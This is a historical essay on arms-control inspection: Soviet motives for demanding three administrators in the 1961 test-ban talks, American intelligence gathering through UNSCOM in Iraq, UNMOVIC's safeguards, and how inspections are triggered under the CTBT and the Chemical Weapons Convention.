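The Soviet position had changed greatly by the time Dean and Godber met Tsarapkin in March 1962. They offered to ban all underground tests and to keep the other concessions of 1961, including the sliding quota, dismissal by seven votes and places for uncommitted states on the teams. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* records that Tsarapkin rejected all international control. He said it might have been necessary five years earlier, but science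 had made it unnecessary. He added that the international situation had changed sharply, that his country now had to worry about military reconnaissance, and that inspectors could be spies. When Godber asked how the powers would settle a dispute over a suspicious tremor, Tsarapkin suggested that they exchange data and consult. The Americans nevertheless continued to call the April 1961 draft their "basic point of departure", in the words of a 1962 United Nations record.

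When Khrushchev accepted a few inspections again that December, the two sides returned to arguing about how many there should be and how to conduct them. The IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, says the talks that opened in January 1963 quickly deadlocked over on-site inspection. According to a United Nations record, the American delegate Charles Stelle called Washington's new figure of seven inspections a year "a token of our genuine interest", but it did not end the deadlock.

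The treaty of August 1963 avoided the question, much as Thompson had suggested two years earlier. Its preamble, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*, names general and complete disarmament "under strict international control" as the parties' principal aim. For the ban itself, the parties created no Commission, Administrator or control posts. They banned tests in the three environments that the Soviet draft of November 1961 had left to national detection, but not the underground tests for which the Western governments had wanted inspectors.

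## Why Moscow asked for it: the explanations and the evidence

Tsarapkin asked for the Administrative Council before he had heard a single Western offer, and he must have known that Washington would refuse. The American delegation could not see why he had done it. Three days later Dean, in *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, a cable to the State Department, listed five possible reasons, which he called "purely speculative":

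1. American opinion favoured either a treaty or a longer moratorium. Moscow might have set an impossible condition so that the United States would break off the talks and take the blame.
2. Moscow might want to delay, or to win concessions on the number of inspections and on staffing.
3. Moscow might want to end the talks itself and use a flat American refusal as the occasion. Dean thought this unlikely, unless the aim was to merge the test-ban talks with those on general disarmament.
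4. Moscow might expect the test-ban inspectorate to become the model for later disarmament bodies, and might not want the model to have a single Administrator. It might then accept one for the test ban in the end, so long as this set no precedent.
5. Moscow might have no firm plan. It might simply feel uncomfortable about having accepted one Administrator at Geneva while it was attacking the single Secretary-General in New York.

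Dean found Tsarapkin friendly but non-committal, and admitted that he could not tell which guess was right.

Later events tested some of these explanations. If Moscow had been bargaining over inspections, Dean's sliding quota of 29 May should have interested it, but Soviet negotiators ignored it. Moscow may have been waiting for the Americans to walk out, but they never did. Dean had thought the merger with general disarmament a remote possibility, but Khrushchev asked Kennedy for it in Vienna ten weeks later.

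Dean's list also omits the possibility that Moscow feared the inspectorate itself, either because Westerners would run it or because inspectors would spy. It does not mention Soviet preparations for nuclear tests either.

Five years later, Jacobson and Stein still thought it "not clear" why the Soviet position had changed. They had the records of the talks, published memoirs, and interviews with American, British and UN officials, but nothing from inside the Soviet government. A Soviet account of one important conversation has since come out of the archives. Khrushchev spent much of 26 July 1961 in the Caucasus with McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) is a translation of the notes two Soviet officials took. Khrushchev was speaking to an American envoy, so the notes are good evidence of the reasons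 he wanted Kennedy to hear but weaker evidence of what he believed.

### Fear of Western control

If the Soviet government feared Western control, we would expect it to have complained about it before the Congo crisis and to have welcomed offers of parity. It did complain early. The first Soviet drafts of 1958 had no chief executive, and Tsarapkin soon told the conference that Westerners predominated in international secretariats.

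He was right about the United Nations. *Position of U.S.S.R. Nationals in the Secretariat* (McDiarmid, 1958), a memo from the UN's acting director of personnel to Hammarskjöld, shows that 34 Soviet citizens held internationally recruited posts. Each country had a "desirable range" that depended largely on what it paid into the UN budget, and the Soviet Union's was 136 to 181. McDiarmid attached a memo of June 1957 in which the director of personnel, J. A. C. Robertson, called the Soviet Union by far the most under-represented of the 25 countries below their range. Robertson's office had set a target of 40 Soviet citizens, less than a third of the minimum, and had not told the Russians.

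Moscow was partly to blame for this. Two senior Soviet diplomats admitted that their government had not sent its best people to the UN or taken the matter seriously. In 1957, UN officials went to Moscow and interviewed 42 candidates for the Secretariat. The officials thought some candidates were hopeless, and then struggled to persuade UN departments to take the better ones. At least two appointments fell through because the Soviet side wanted a higher grade.

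In November 1957 Hammarskjöld offered to consider permanent contracts for some Soviet staff if Moscow gave up the right to recall them. By the following March Moscow had not formally replied. An official whose government can recall him at any time has good reason to please it. Moscow later claimed that no official is neutral, and by keeping the right of recall it had helped make that true of its own citizens.

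In November 1960 the Czechoslovak delegate took the complaint to the General Assembly's committee on budgets and staff. He counted the professional and senior posts and demanded an equal share for each of the three groups of states. The table gives his figures, from the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 791st Meeting* (1960), and the change needed to give each group a third.

| Citizens of | Posts | Share | Change needed for equal thirds |
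|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its military allies | 864 | 74% | about 475 fewer |
| Neutral countries | 220 | 19% | about 169 more |
| Socialist countries | 84 | 7% | about 305 more |

The count treats every official from a country allied with Washington as Western, whatever he thought. But Hammarskjöld conceded in his own report to the committee that the number of staff from Eastern Europe "still falls far short of what is desirable". The same report also showed North America as under-represented, at 76 percent of the midpoint of its range, because the formula based the ranges on financial contributions. The Czechoslovak delegate called this absurd.

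Other governments accepted the complaint more readily than the remedy. Yugoslavia and Cuba wanted a better distribution of staff, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 797th Meeting* (1960). But Liberia's delegate asked what would happen to countries like his own that belonged to none of the three groups. Belgium's delegate refused to classify staff by bloc and pointed out that some governments had long declined to supply officials or had insisted on political control over them.

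The complaint about the distribution of UN staff began before the Congo crisis and outlasted the demand for three Secretaries-General. Albania's delegate said that the Soviet Union had raised the matter as early as the Assembly's second session, in 1947. According to a United Nations record, the Soviet delegate Tugarinov told the committee at a session before the crisis that the distribution of staff had an important bearing on the UN's work. According to another United Nations record, a speaker at a later session was still arguing that a fairer distribution would prevent "illegal operations" like the one in the Congo.

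Moscow did have a senior man in the Secretariat. In May 1960 Hammarskjöld put Arkadev in charge of the department for political and Security Council affairs, as the United Nations announced in *Secretary-General Appoints New Under-Secretary for Department of Political and Security Council Affairs* (1960). The Czechoslovak delegate said that the department's work had in practice passed to Hammarskjöld's executive office, where an American had ten people under him, nine of them from NATO countries. If Moscow believed this, it had a reason to doubt that two deputies of its own would protect it at the Control Organization, since an Administrator could bypass deputies but not colleagues whose consent he needed.

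The Administrative Council would have let each of its members block decisions, a power that went beyond the earlier Soviet position, under which deputies would have helped to prepare them. Jacobson and Stein understate this change when they call the Council only a slight modification of that position. But Arkadev's experience, at least as his allies described it, suggests how a government could move from proposing deputies to proposing the Council.

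Moscow's response to offers of parity is harder to reconcile with this fear. It accepted the 4-4-3 division of the Control Commission on 7 April, as one would expect. But the Western draft of April 1961 also offered equal numbers of staff from the two alliances and two deputies acceptable to Moscow, and Tsarapkin paid these offers little attention. A government that was mainly afraid of being outnumbered would have explored them, if only to ask for more.

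McCloy made the argument to Khrushchev in July. He wondered aloud whether Khrushchev knew that the two sides had agreed on parity in the Commission, and added that instruments, not an official, would determine when a suspicious event had occurred. Khrushchev's reply addressed only McCloy's separate point about hidden bombs.

Tsarapkin's own words are a further difficulty. Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, cited three of his remarks from 1960 in a speech to parliament after the Soviet Union resumed testing. According to Menzies (1961), in *Nuclear Test*, Tsarapkin said in January that among three thousand million people the two sides would always find someone they could agree on. In February he said that neutral countries could always supply "a really neutral person" for the post of Administrator, and in June he said again that they could always find someone acceptable to both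 sides. Menzies contrasted these remarks with the Soviet memorandum from Vienna, which denied that neutral men could exist.

The contradiction is real, but only the February remark contains a claim that anyone is neutral. In January and June Tsarapkin said that the two sides could agree on a person, which was safe to say while his government could veto the appointment. He was also trying at the time to subordinate the Administrator to the Commission "in all his acts". In early 1960, then, Moscow was prepared to accept a neutral official under close supervision, but a year later it was not. A general fear of Western control cannot explain the change, because Moscow had held that fear throughout.

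The fear was probably sincere, since Soviet and allied delegates pressed the point for years in a staffing committee that few people outside the UN followed. It was well founded about the UN Secretariat but much less so about the staff of the Control Organization, whose draft rules would have prevented a Western majority. The Soviets had more reason to fear the Administrator, who under the Western draft could have sent a team into the Soviet Union without any Soviet official's consent.

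### Fear of spies

Khrushchev told McCloy that inspection groups would "roam throughout the entire country" and that this would be espionage, giving the American General Staff what it had long sought. He said the United States had already tried to look at Soviet territory from the air, first by proposing agreed flights and then with the U-2, and that inspectors would have even better opportunities. He turned immediately to the executive, saying that Moscow could not trust Hammarskjöld or anyone else who might behave as master in its country and use his position for the West, because Moscow would have no way to respond.

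If Moscow mainly feared spying, it should have objected more to travelling inspectors than to fixed posts, and it did. In 1960 it offered to accept 15 control posts on its territory but only 3 inspections a year. The distinction went back at least to May 1955. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, describes a Soviet plan of that month to put foreign observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning of a surprise attack. The Soviet government also argued that states distrusted one another too much to open their industrial plants to international inspectors.

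The fear also outlasted the demand for three administrators. In November 1961 Moscow rejected any international inspectorate, and the following March Tsarapkin justified this by citing the danger of military reconnaissance. If Moscow had been worried only about who ran the inspectorate, it could have kept asking for a different executive.

But this fear was at least six years old, so it does not explain why Moscow made a new demand in March 1961. A veto would also have added little protection if Moscow had kept the inspection quota at three. It would mainly have stopped the West from choosing, among dozens of tremors of uncertain origin, the ones nearest to a secret military site. Khrushchev evidently thought a few visits tolerable in return for a treaty, since he again offered two or three inspections in December 1962, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

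The fear had some basis. The United States had flown spy planes over the Soviet Union until the Soviets shot one down, and it was unlikely to ignore what its inspectors saw. McCloy told Khrushchev that the Americans were not seeking espionage, but he also explained why inspectors would need military information. Inspectors who watch a country destroy weapons learn only how many it destroyed. To know how many remain, they must also know how many it had at the start, so someone has to count the arsenal before disarmament begins.

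McCloy was talking about general disarmament, for which inspectors would have needed much the same facts as an enemy's planners. A team checking a test ban would have needed far less, because it could look for a tunnel or a shaft within a few hundred square kilometres without having to count missiles. The danger of espionage was therefore greater under general disarmament, at least until the weapons were gone.

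Khrushchev told McCloy that under general disarmament there would be no veto, no troika and no forbidden territory, and that factories and scientific institutions would be open to unconditional inspection. McCloy asked whether he meant only once disarmament was complete. "No, in the process of disarmament," Khrushchev answered. McCloy called this an interesting statement and pointed out that the country would still have weapons during the process.

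The Soviet memorandum from Vienna had taken a different position seven weeks earlier. The passage Menzies quoted stated that no control could be free from intelligence work as long as states kept their armed forces. By that reasoning, inspectors who arrived halfway through disarmament would still be spies. Khrushchev may not have thought the offer through, or he may not have expected anyone to accept it. In either case, his fear of spies was real but more flexible than he made it sound when he refused a test ban.

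### Time to prepare tests

The Soviet Union began its new series of nuclear tests on 1 September 1961. Jacobson and Stein report that experts thought such a large series must have taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or more. If preparations took six months, they began around 1 March, about three weeks before Tsarapkin asked for three administrators; if they took a year, they began in September 1960, when Khrushchev first demanded three Secretaries-General. Jacobson and Stein think preparations could have begun even earlier, soon after the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960.

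The Soviet Union was therefore almost certainly preparing to test when Tsarapkin spoke. Menzies concluded that Soviet participation in the talks had "for some time been a sham". Jacobson and Stein are more careful, because a government might prepare to test simply to have the choice, and Moscow could have made the decision shortly before the first explosion.

If Moscow was playing for time, it would have kept the talks going without letting them succeed, then lost interest in them once it was ready to test. Much of this happened. Soviet negotiators kept attending until Moscow announced the tests, but showed little interest in any Western offer after 7 April. On 13 September, Menzies predicted that Moscow would propose another unconditional suspension as soon as it had finished its test series. On 28 November, four weeks after its largest explosion, Moscow proposed a ban without inspectors.

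A wish to delay explains why Soviet negotiators left so many offers unanswered, but it does not explain why they asked for three administrators. The two sides had been deadlocked over the inspection quota for months and could have stayed that way. Instead, Moscow withdrew a point it had already accepted, which drew attention to its bad faith and risked provoking the West into leaving the talks and so ending the delay.

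Khrushchev's remarks to McCloy are also hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the Americans hopeful. He said that the two sides would not reach agreement at Geneva. He added that designers with new inventions were pressing him to resume testing, that he had held them off for the time being, and that Western threats over Berlin were helping them. He called whether to resume "a question of the future", 37 days before the first explosion. He may have been hiding a decision he had already made, but he gave McCloy a fairly broad hint that testing could resume.

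One remark in the same conversation suggests a variation on this explanation. Soviet scientists had proposed a bomb with the force of 100 million tons of TNT and told Khrushchev that they would need to test it. He said he had replied that the Americans might begin testing first "and thereby help us". If the United States had broken off the talks over an unacceptable demand and then resumed testing, Moscow could have followed without taking the blame. This was Dean's first guess, and Jacobson and Stein note that Earl Voss, another early historian of the talks, also thought Moscow was trying to make the West leave. The theory fits Khrushchev's promise in Vienna not to test before the Americans did. But his hope in July that the Americans would test first is weak evidence that he had such a plan in March.

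Another possible explanation is Soviet concern about French tests, which Tsarapkin complained about on 21 March. Jacobson and Stein point out that Moscow must have known that the French devices were too simple to interest the Americans or the British. They still think it plausible that Moscow was worried, because the tests showed that a treaty among three powers might not stop a fourth. Khrushchev told McCloy much the same, and said that in Mao Zedong's place he would test a bomb as well. This concern could have made a treaty less attractive to him, but no arrangement of administrators in Vienna would have restrained France or China.

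### The UN campaign and later disarmament bodies

McCloy suggested that China wanted time to build a bomb and had pressed Moscow to put off an agreement. Khrushchev denied it and said the reason for the change was the Congo. He would have denied Chinese pressure whether or not it existed, so his denial is little evidence against it. His Congo explanation has better support.

The dates fit the Congo explanation well. In June 1960 Tsarapkin said for the last time that the two sides could find an acceptable Administrator. The Congo became independent on 30 June, and by late September Khrushchev was telling the General Assembly that one man could not serve three groups of states. When Tsarapkin applied the idea to the Control Organization, he cited the Congo as his main example. Of the explanations considered here, only this one accounts for both why Moscow changed its mind and why it settled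 on the number three.

This explanation still leaves a gap of six months. The Geneva conference was still meeting in November 1960, and Tsarapkin was making new demands about control posts, but he did not mention three administrators. If consistency had been urgent, he could have raised it then. Jacobson and Stein suggest that neither side wanted to act in the last days of Eisenhower's presidency, and the conference did not meet again until 21 March. They also report that on 9 March Khrushchev apparently told the American ambassador, Thompson, to expect the new attitude. The decision therefore probably came before Dean had presented any of his offers, though newspapers had already described some of them.

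A single neutral Administrator in Vienna would have been awkward for Moscow, because Western governments could have asked why a neutral official was acceptable for nuclear inspections but not for the United Nations. Dean recognised this embarrassment in the last of his guesses, and the explanation does not require an elaborate Soviet plan.

His guess about precedents for general disarmament was less accurate. He thought Moscow might eventually accept one Administrator for the test ban while insisting on three for wider disarmament. Khrushchev instead insisted on three for the test ban and told McCloy that he would oppose a troika under general disarmament even if the Americans asked for one.

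Moscow did keep the troika principle for international military forces. Menzies quoted a passage of the Vienna memorandum that called for the main groups of states to be "equally represented on the command" of such forces. Khrushchev had told the Assembly in 1960 that he would not trust a single commander, and he kept to that position. He therefore probably cared more about setting a precedent for the United Nations and any troops it might command than for future inspectorates.

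In New York, Moscow settled for equal numbers of Soviet-bloc and NATO advisers, who had no power to stop Thant. After his appointment in November 1961, he named eight principal advisers, including two from NATO countries (the United States and France) and two from the Soviet bloc (the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia). According to a United Nations history, their monthly meetings were a concession to political pressure, and Thant quietly let them lapse within a year.

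A similar compromise might have worked for the Control Organization, but it was never tried. Less than four weeks after Thant's appointment, Tsarapkin presented a treaty with no inspectorate. If Moscow had been holding out at Geneva only to stay consistent with its UN campaign, it should have become more flexible once that campaign was over. Instead it rejected the whole system, so something else must have turned it against inspection or against the treaty.

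### Which explanations can hold together

The Congo crisis, fear of spies and preparations for testing each explain a different part of Moscow's behaviour. The Congo crisis is the best explanation of the demand for three officials. Fear of spies gave Moscow a reason to want a veto over inspectors in particular, and to keep refusing them when the three officials were no longer at issue. The preparations suggest why it was willing to damage the talks. Moscow could have disliked the treaty as a whole and found it convenient to object to one clause, even if that objection was sincere.

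Two of the possible accounts contradict each other. In one, Khrushchev had already made a final decision in March to test that autumn, and would not have signed a treaty even if the West had accepted three administrators. In the other, the demand was a real condition, and he would have signed if the West had met it. His remarks to McCloy, made within a few minutes of each other, support both accounts. "We won't agree without a 'troika'" sounds like a condition, but he then said, without attaching any condition, that the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty.

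Moscow's acceptance of 4-4-3 on 7 April is the last clear sign that it was still bargaining. By early June Khrushchev wanted to merge the test ban with general disarmament, and by late July he had ruled out an agreement at Geneva. The troika demand most likely began as a real objection to a single executive, sharpened by the Congo crisis, and became an excuse as Soviet interest in the treaty faded. The evidence that the objection was real is stronger than the evidence that it became an excuse, because nothing in the record shows when Khrushchev decided to test.

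## Iraq, 1991 to 1999: UN inspectors and American intelligence

Khrushchev had told Kennedy's envoy that inspectors would be spies, but the Control Organization never existed, so nobody could find out whether he was right. Thirty years later the United Nations sent weapons inspectors to Iraq, and in January 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had collected intelligence through them.

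The Security Council created this inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. In accepting the ceasefire, Iraq agreed to declare its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, allow immediate inspections, and let UNSCOM supervise the weapons' destruction. The IAEA had the same task for nuclear weapons. Economic sanctions would stay in force until Iraq had disarmed. A single Executive Chairman ran UNSCOM and answered to the Council. The Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus held the post until 1997, followed by Richard Butler of Australia.

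A panel that the Security Council appointed in 1999 concluded that UNSCOM's inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's forbidden weapons. According to the United Nations' *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999), the inspectors had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and over 88,000 chemical munitions. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work.

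### Why UNSCOM depended on governments

National governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. In Frontline's interview *Richard Butler*, Butler said he would ask member states for a biologist or two chemists, choose among the people they offered, and try to keep a geographic balance. Some 40 or 50 countries helped. Many of the experts came from defence or intelligence agencies because, as Butler pointed out, health ministries do not employ weapons specialists. Each expert signed an agreement not to pass information to unauthorised people while working for UNSCOM. Butler took it for granted that they reported to their governments once they got home, whether they were Russian, French or American.

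UNSCOM also needed information it could not collect itself, because Iraq hid much of what it was supposed to declare. In 1991 a team under the American inspector David Kay photographed trucks slipping out the back gate of a military base with equipment for enriching uranium. Kay says in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, that he doubts he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. In July 1992 inspectors waited for days outside the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where they believed Iraq kept an archive on its weapons, until a crowd and an attempted stabbing drove them off. When Iraq later let a team in, the documents were gone.

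The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, joined UNSCOM in 1991 to help interpret the photographs. He said in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that the UN had no photo interpreters of its own and that he found the American analysis inadequate. From July 1995, with permission from Ekéus and Washington, he took U-2 film to Israel. The Israelis added what they knew from other sources and saw American imagery in return. Ritter said some American officials opposed this because they were losing control of the information that reached UNSCOM.

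In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, defected and revealed how much UNSCOM had missed. He said the units that hid the weapons were the ones that guarded Saddam. Anyone who eavesdropped on those units to find weapons would also learn about the president's security.

### Radio intercepts and hidden antennas

The Boston Globe and the Washington Post broke the story on 6 January 1999. Two days later the Post published a fuller account by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which describes an operation that changed hands halfway through. In *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, Klevnas reproduced that account for a discussion list.

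In 1996 Ekéus approved Ritter's plan for inspectors to carry commercial radio scanners. The inspectors recorded the coded traffic of Saddam's security units and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were coming and orders to hide material. The translations always came too late to catch anyone, but they showed UNSCOM how the concealment worked. Ekéus said that in early 1997 he had told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam.

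In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the scanners with automatic receivers that sent the signals by satellite to its National Security Agency. Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) adds that American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff to install them. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that Washington wanted only foreigners with American security clearances to operate the equipment. Within UNSCOM, Washington shared what it considered relevant only with Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. It kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. The Americans supplied partial transcripts, although Israel had supplied complete ones. UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans eventually invited them to inspect the raw material.

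On 2 March 1999 the Post reported a second operation. In 1996 American technicians had installed radio relays so that UNSCOM could watch its cameras at Iraqi sites from Baghdad. According to the Post's sources, the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, distinguished this operation from the radio intercepts because UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and their purpose had nothing to do with its mandate.

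The people involved gave different accounts:

- **American officials** defended the radio intercepts as help that the Security Council had asked all states to give, and called anything extra a bonus. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, denied that the United States had worked "with anyone at UNSCOM" to collect information for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime. As Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted, this did not rule out collecting such information while looking for weapons. It did not rule out acting behind UNSCOM's back either. Spokesmen refused to discuss the antennas directly.
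- **Butler** said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody and that he had not handed an operation to the Americans. Of the antennas he said that they would have been wrong if they existed, but "I can't know what I don't know".
- **Ekéus** told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that UN inspectors had run and controlled the eavesdropping. He called the antennas "a fatal lack of judgment". By 2002 he was accusing the United States and other powers of having exploited the inspection teams, partly to track Saddam, according to The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*.
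- **Ritter** agreed that UNSCOM had been in charge at first, and said that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. He said the Americans "bullied their way in" in 1998 and gave UNSCOM nothing back.

Ritter is a valuable witness up to the spring of 1998 and a weaker one afterwards, because Washington then cut off his access to the intercepts. When he resigned that August, he complained that the United States was too soft on Iraq. He made the CIA's control of UNSCOM his main charge only later. The two complaints are compatible, but Butler also accused him of inventing a meeting between Butler and the American Secretary of State.

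Several points remain in dispute. American officials said they took over because Iraqis might have killed an inspector caught with a scanner, while Ritter said the Americans wanted sole control and had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw. The officials also said they had cut off only Ritter, not UNSCOM, but Butler and Duelfer could not independently check that they were getting everything relevant. Press accounts disagree on whether the eavesdropping stopped when the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Lynch's sources believed it was continuing, while Time reported that the departing inspectors had carried the devices out in their luggage.

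The most serious dispute is over whether military planners used intelligence gathered through UNSCOM to choose bombing targets. Just after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft attacked Iraq for four days. Ritter said the bombs hit the sleeping quarters of Saddam's guards at a barracks only his team had discovered. Butler doubted that the Pentagon would have relied on UNSCOM for its targets. American officials conceded to Time that the intercepts could have provided details of possible targets, but said they were only moderately useful. This evidence shows only that the planners could have used the intercepts.

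### Helping the inspectors and using them

It mattered to the inspectors whether a government was supplying help they had requested, for their own task and under their control, or using their access for its own purposes. Iraq blurred the distinction by treating all this cooperation as espionage, as did a White House aide who told Time that spying on Iraq was UNSCOM's whole purpose.

| Operation | Did UNSCOM's chairman approve it? | Who controlled the results? | Did it serve UNSCOM's task? |
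|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 photographs | Yes | The United States supplied the film, and UNSCOM could seek a second opinion. | Yes |
| Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Yes | UNSCOM ran the collection, and three governments did the decoding. | Yes, with some by-products |
| Automatic receivers, 1998 | Butler accepted American technology but denied giving up control. | The United States | Partly |
| Hidden antennas, from 1996 | No | The United States | No |

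The U-2 flights and the scanners helped the inspectors, even though Washington also learned things from them that it wanted for other reasons. If the Post's account is right, Washington simply used the inspectors as cover for the antennas. Ekéus's later remarks make the account more believable, since he had good reason to defend the organization he had built.

The 1998 operation is hard to judge. It began with a real need, and UNSCOM received some of the intelligence it produced. But once the Americans alone decided what was relevant, Butler could not tell whether the operation mainly served him or them. Kay called the inspectors' relationship with the intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil". He expected that the longer it lasted, the more the agencies would use their access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

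### Russia, France and China

In 1991 the Council had firmly supported the inspectors. After Iraqi troops held Kay's team in a car park for four days, he briefed the Council's members, and Cuba and Yemen were the first to support him. The journalist Robin Wright said in Frontline that within about a year Russia, France and China were calling for some easing of sanctions. She attributed this to money, since Iraq owed Russia billions for weapons and the French and Chinese wanted oil and reconstruction contracts.

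The disclosures therefore neither created the split nor ended the inspections. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* dates Iraq's ban on inspections to 5 August 1998 and its ban on monitoring to 31 October, months before the first press reports. The December bombing, which the Council had not authorised, then deepened the split.

The disclosures made it very hard to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for its abolition. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, Crossette (1999) cited diplomats who said that neither the inspection system nor Butler was likely to last. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Some American officials suspected that the staff of the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had leaked the story to force Butler out, since Russia and China already wanted him gone.

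On 17 December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 passed by 11 votes to none, with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). Russia, France and China did not use their vetoes against the resolution, but all three objected when Annan nominated Ekéus, with strong American support, to run the new body. The French ambassador remarked that a new body meant "a new person in charge", Disarmament Diplomacy reported. The Council settled on Hans Blix, a Swede who had led the IAEA.

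### The rules for UNMOVIC

Resolution 1284 made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the ban on taking instructions from governments. Blix turned this into a detailed plan in April 2000, which United Nations (2000) contains:

- **Pay.** The UN would employ and pay the staff. Experts whom governments supplied free of charge could work for UNMOVIC only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.
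- **Extra inspectors.** UNMOVIC would train outside specialists, keep them on a list and give them UN contracts when it needed them.
- **Intelligence.** Governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to one small office, which would judge its value. The flow had to be "one-way only" and confined to UNMOVIC's mandate, though staff could ask a government to clarify something or tell it what would be useful.
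- **Equipment.** UNMOVIC would install and maintain its own equipment and fly its own aircraft.

Blix remained the sole executive. A College of Commissioners would advise him, but he did not need its consent. According to RFE/RL, he said he would immediately fire anyone who followed instructions from a government.

These rules guarded well against a repeat of the 1998 operation. A foreign agency could no longer run a listening system through the inspectorate and decide which results to share, because raw intelligence would then pass from the inspectorate to the agency. The new contracts also removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since inspectors' salaries no longer came from their own governments.

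The rules were less effective against what Butler had described. An expert on a short UN contract may return to a job in a defence ministry, where a promise of confidentiality is hard to enforce. Hammarskjöld had worried about the loyalty of officials on short loan for the same reason. A government could also influence inspections without receiving any information, by choosing which tips to pass on. If UNMOVIC asked it for specific further details, the request alone would reveal something about what the inspectors knew.

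To find a hidden antenna, UNMOVIC would have needed technicians able to take apart every device it accepted. UN salaries and the one-way rule would not have exposed one. The panel had recommended independent purchasing and written specifications for all monitoring equipment, but under Blix's plan UNMOVIC would still obtain equipment in cooperation with governments.

The loss of skill is difficult to separate from the effects of the long break in inspections. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. Blix acknowledged a loss of knowledge but blamed it on the absence of inspections. He said in Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* that he expected to hire some of the old inspectors for their experience.

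The one-way rule probably also limited the information UNMOVIC received. Israel had received American photographs in return for its help, and UNMOVIC could offer nothing similar. The panel hoped that better security would encourage governments to share more. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said that his contacts with intelligence agencies had so far produced nothing significant. But Iraq kept his inspectors out until November 2002, so the agencies had little reason to hurry.

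### How far Iraq resembles the test-ban case

UNSCOM was much more intrusive than the Control Organization would have been. The Security Council imposed it on a defeated country that had no veto and could not send inspectors to Nevada in return. Its teams could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, backed by the threat of American bombing. Under the test-ban plan, the Soviet Union would have helped to run the inspectorate and admitted only a limited number of teams, each to a small area. Inspectors looking for a test shaft would also have had no reason to eavesdrop on Khrushchev's bodyguards.

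The opportunity for espionage was therefore far greater in Iraq than under a test ban, and so was the temptation, because Washington wanted Saddam gone. The case shows that even an honest chief executive from a third country can lose track of what his staff and equipment are doing, though it does not show that test-ban inspectors would have spied.

It also shows that the nationality of the staff may reveal little about who controls the information. One of UNSCOM's senior inspectors, Nikita Smidovich, was Russian, but the Americans restricted the 1998 intercepts to Butler and Duelfer. A Russian co-chairman with a veto over Butler's decisions could have refused that arrangement if someone had told him about it. The veto would not have helped against the antennas, which the Americans reportedly hid from everyone at UNSCOM. He could also have used it to stop the surprise inspections.

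## Three later treaties: who starts an inspection, who leads and who inspects

States that negotiate as equals, unlike defeated Iraq, have to agree on who controls the inspectors. Since the failure at Geneva, they have agreed on this for nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests, including those underground, but it is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. None of the three regimes has a group of chief executives who must agree, and no state has a veto in any of their councils.

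### Two rules for starting an inspection

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires a vote before inspectors may set out. A state that suspects a nuclear explosion sends its evidence to the Executive Council and the Director-General. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members vote for it. The team would reach the border within six days of the request.

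Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention reverses this. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within 12 hours of the request. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 council members, or 31 votes, and is allowed only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

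Under the test-ban treaty, 22 council members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away, because only 29 are left to vote for it. In the OPCW, opponents need 31 votes to stop an inspection, so it goes ahead if 11 members don't join them. A government that abstains thus helps the accused state under the test-ban treaty and the accuser in the OPCW.

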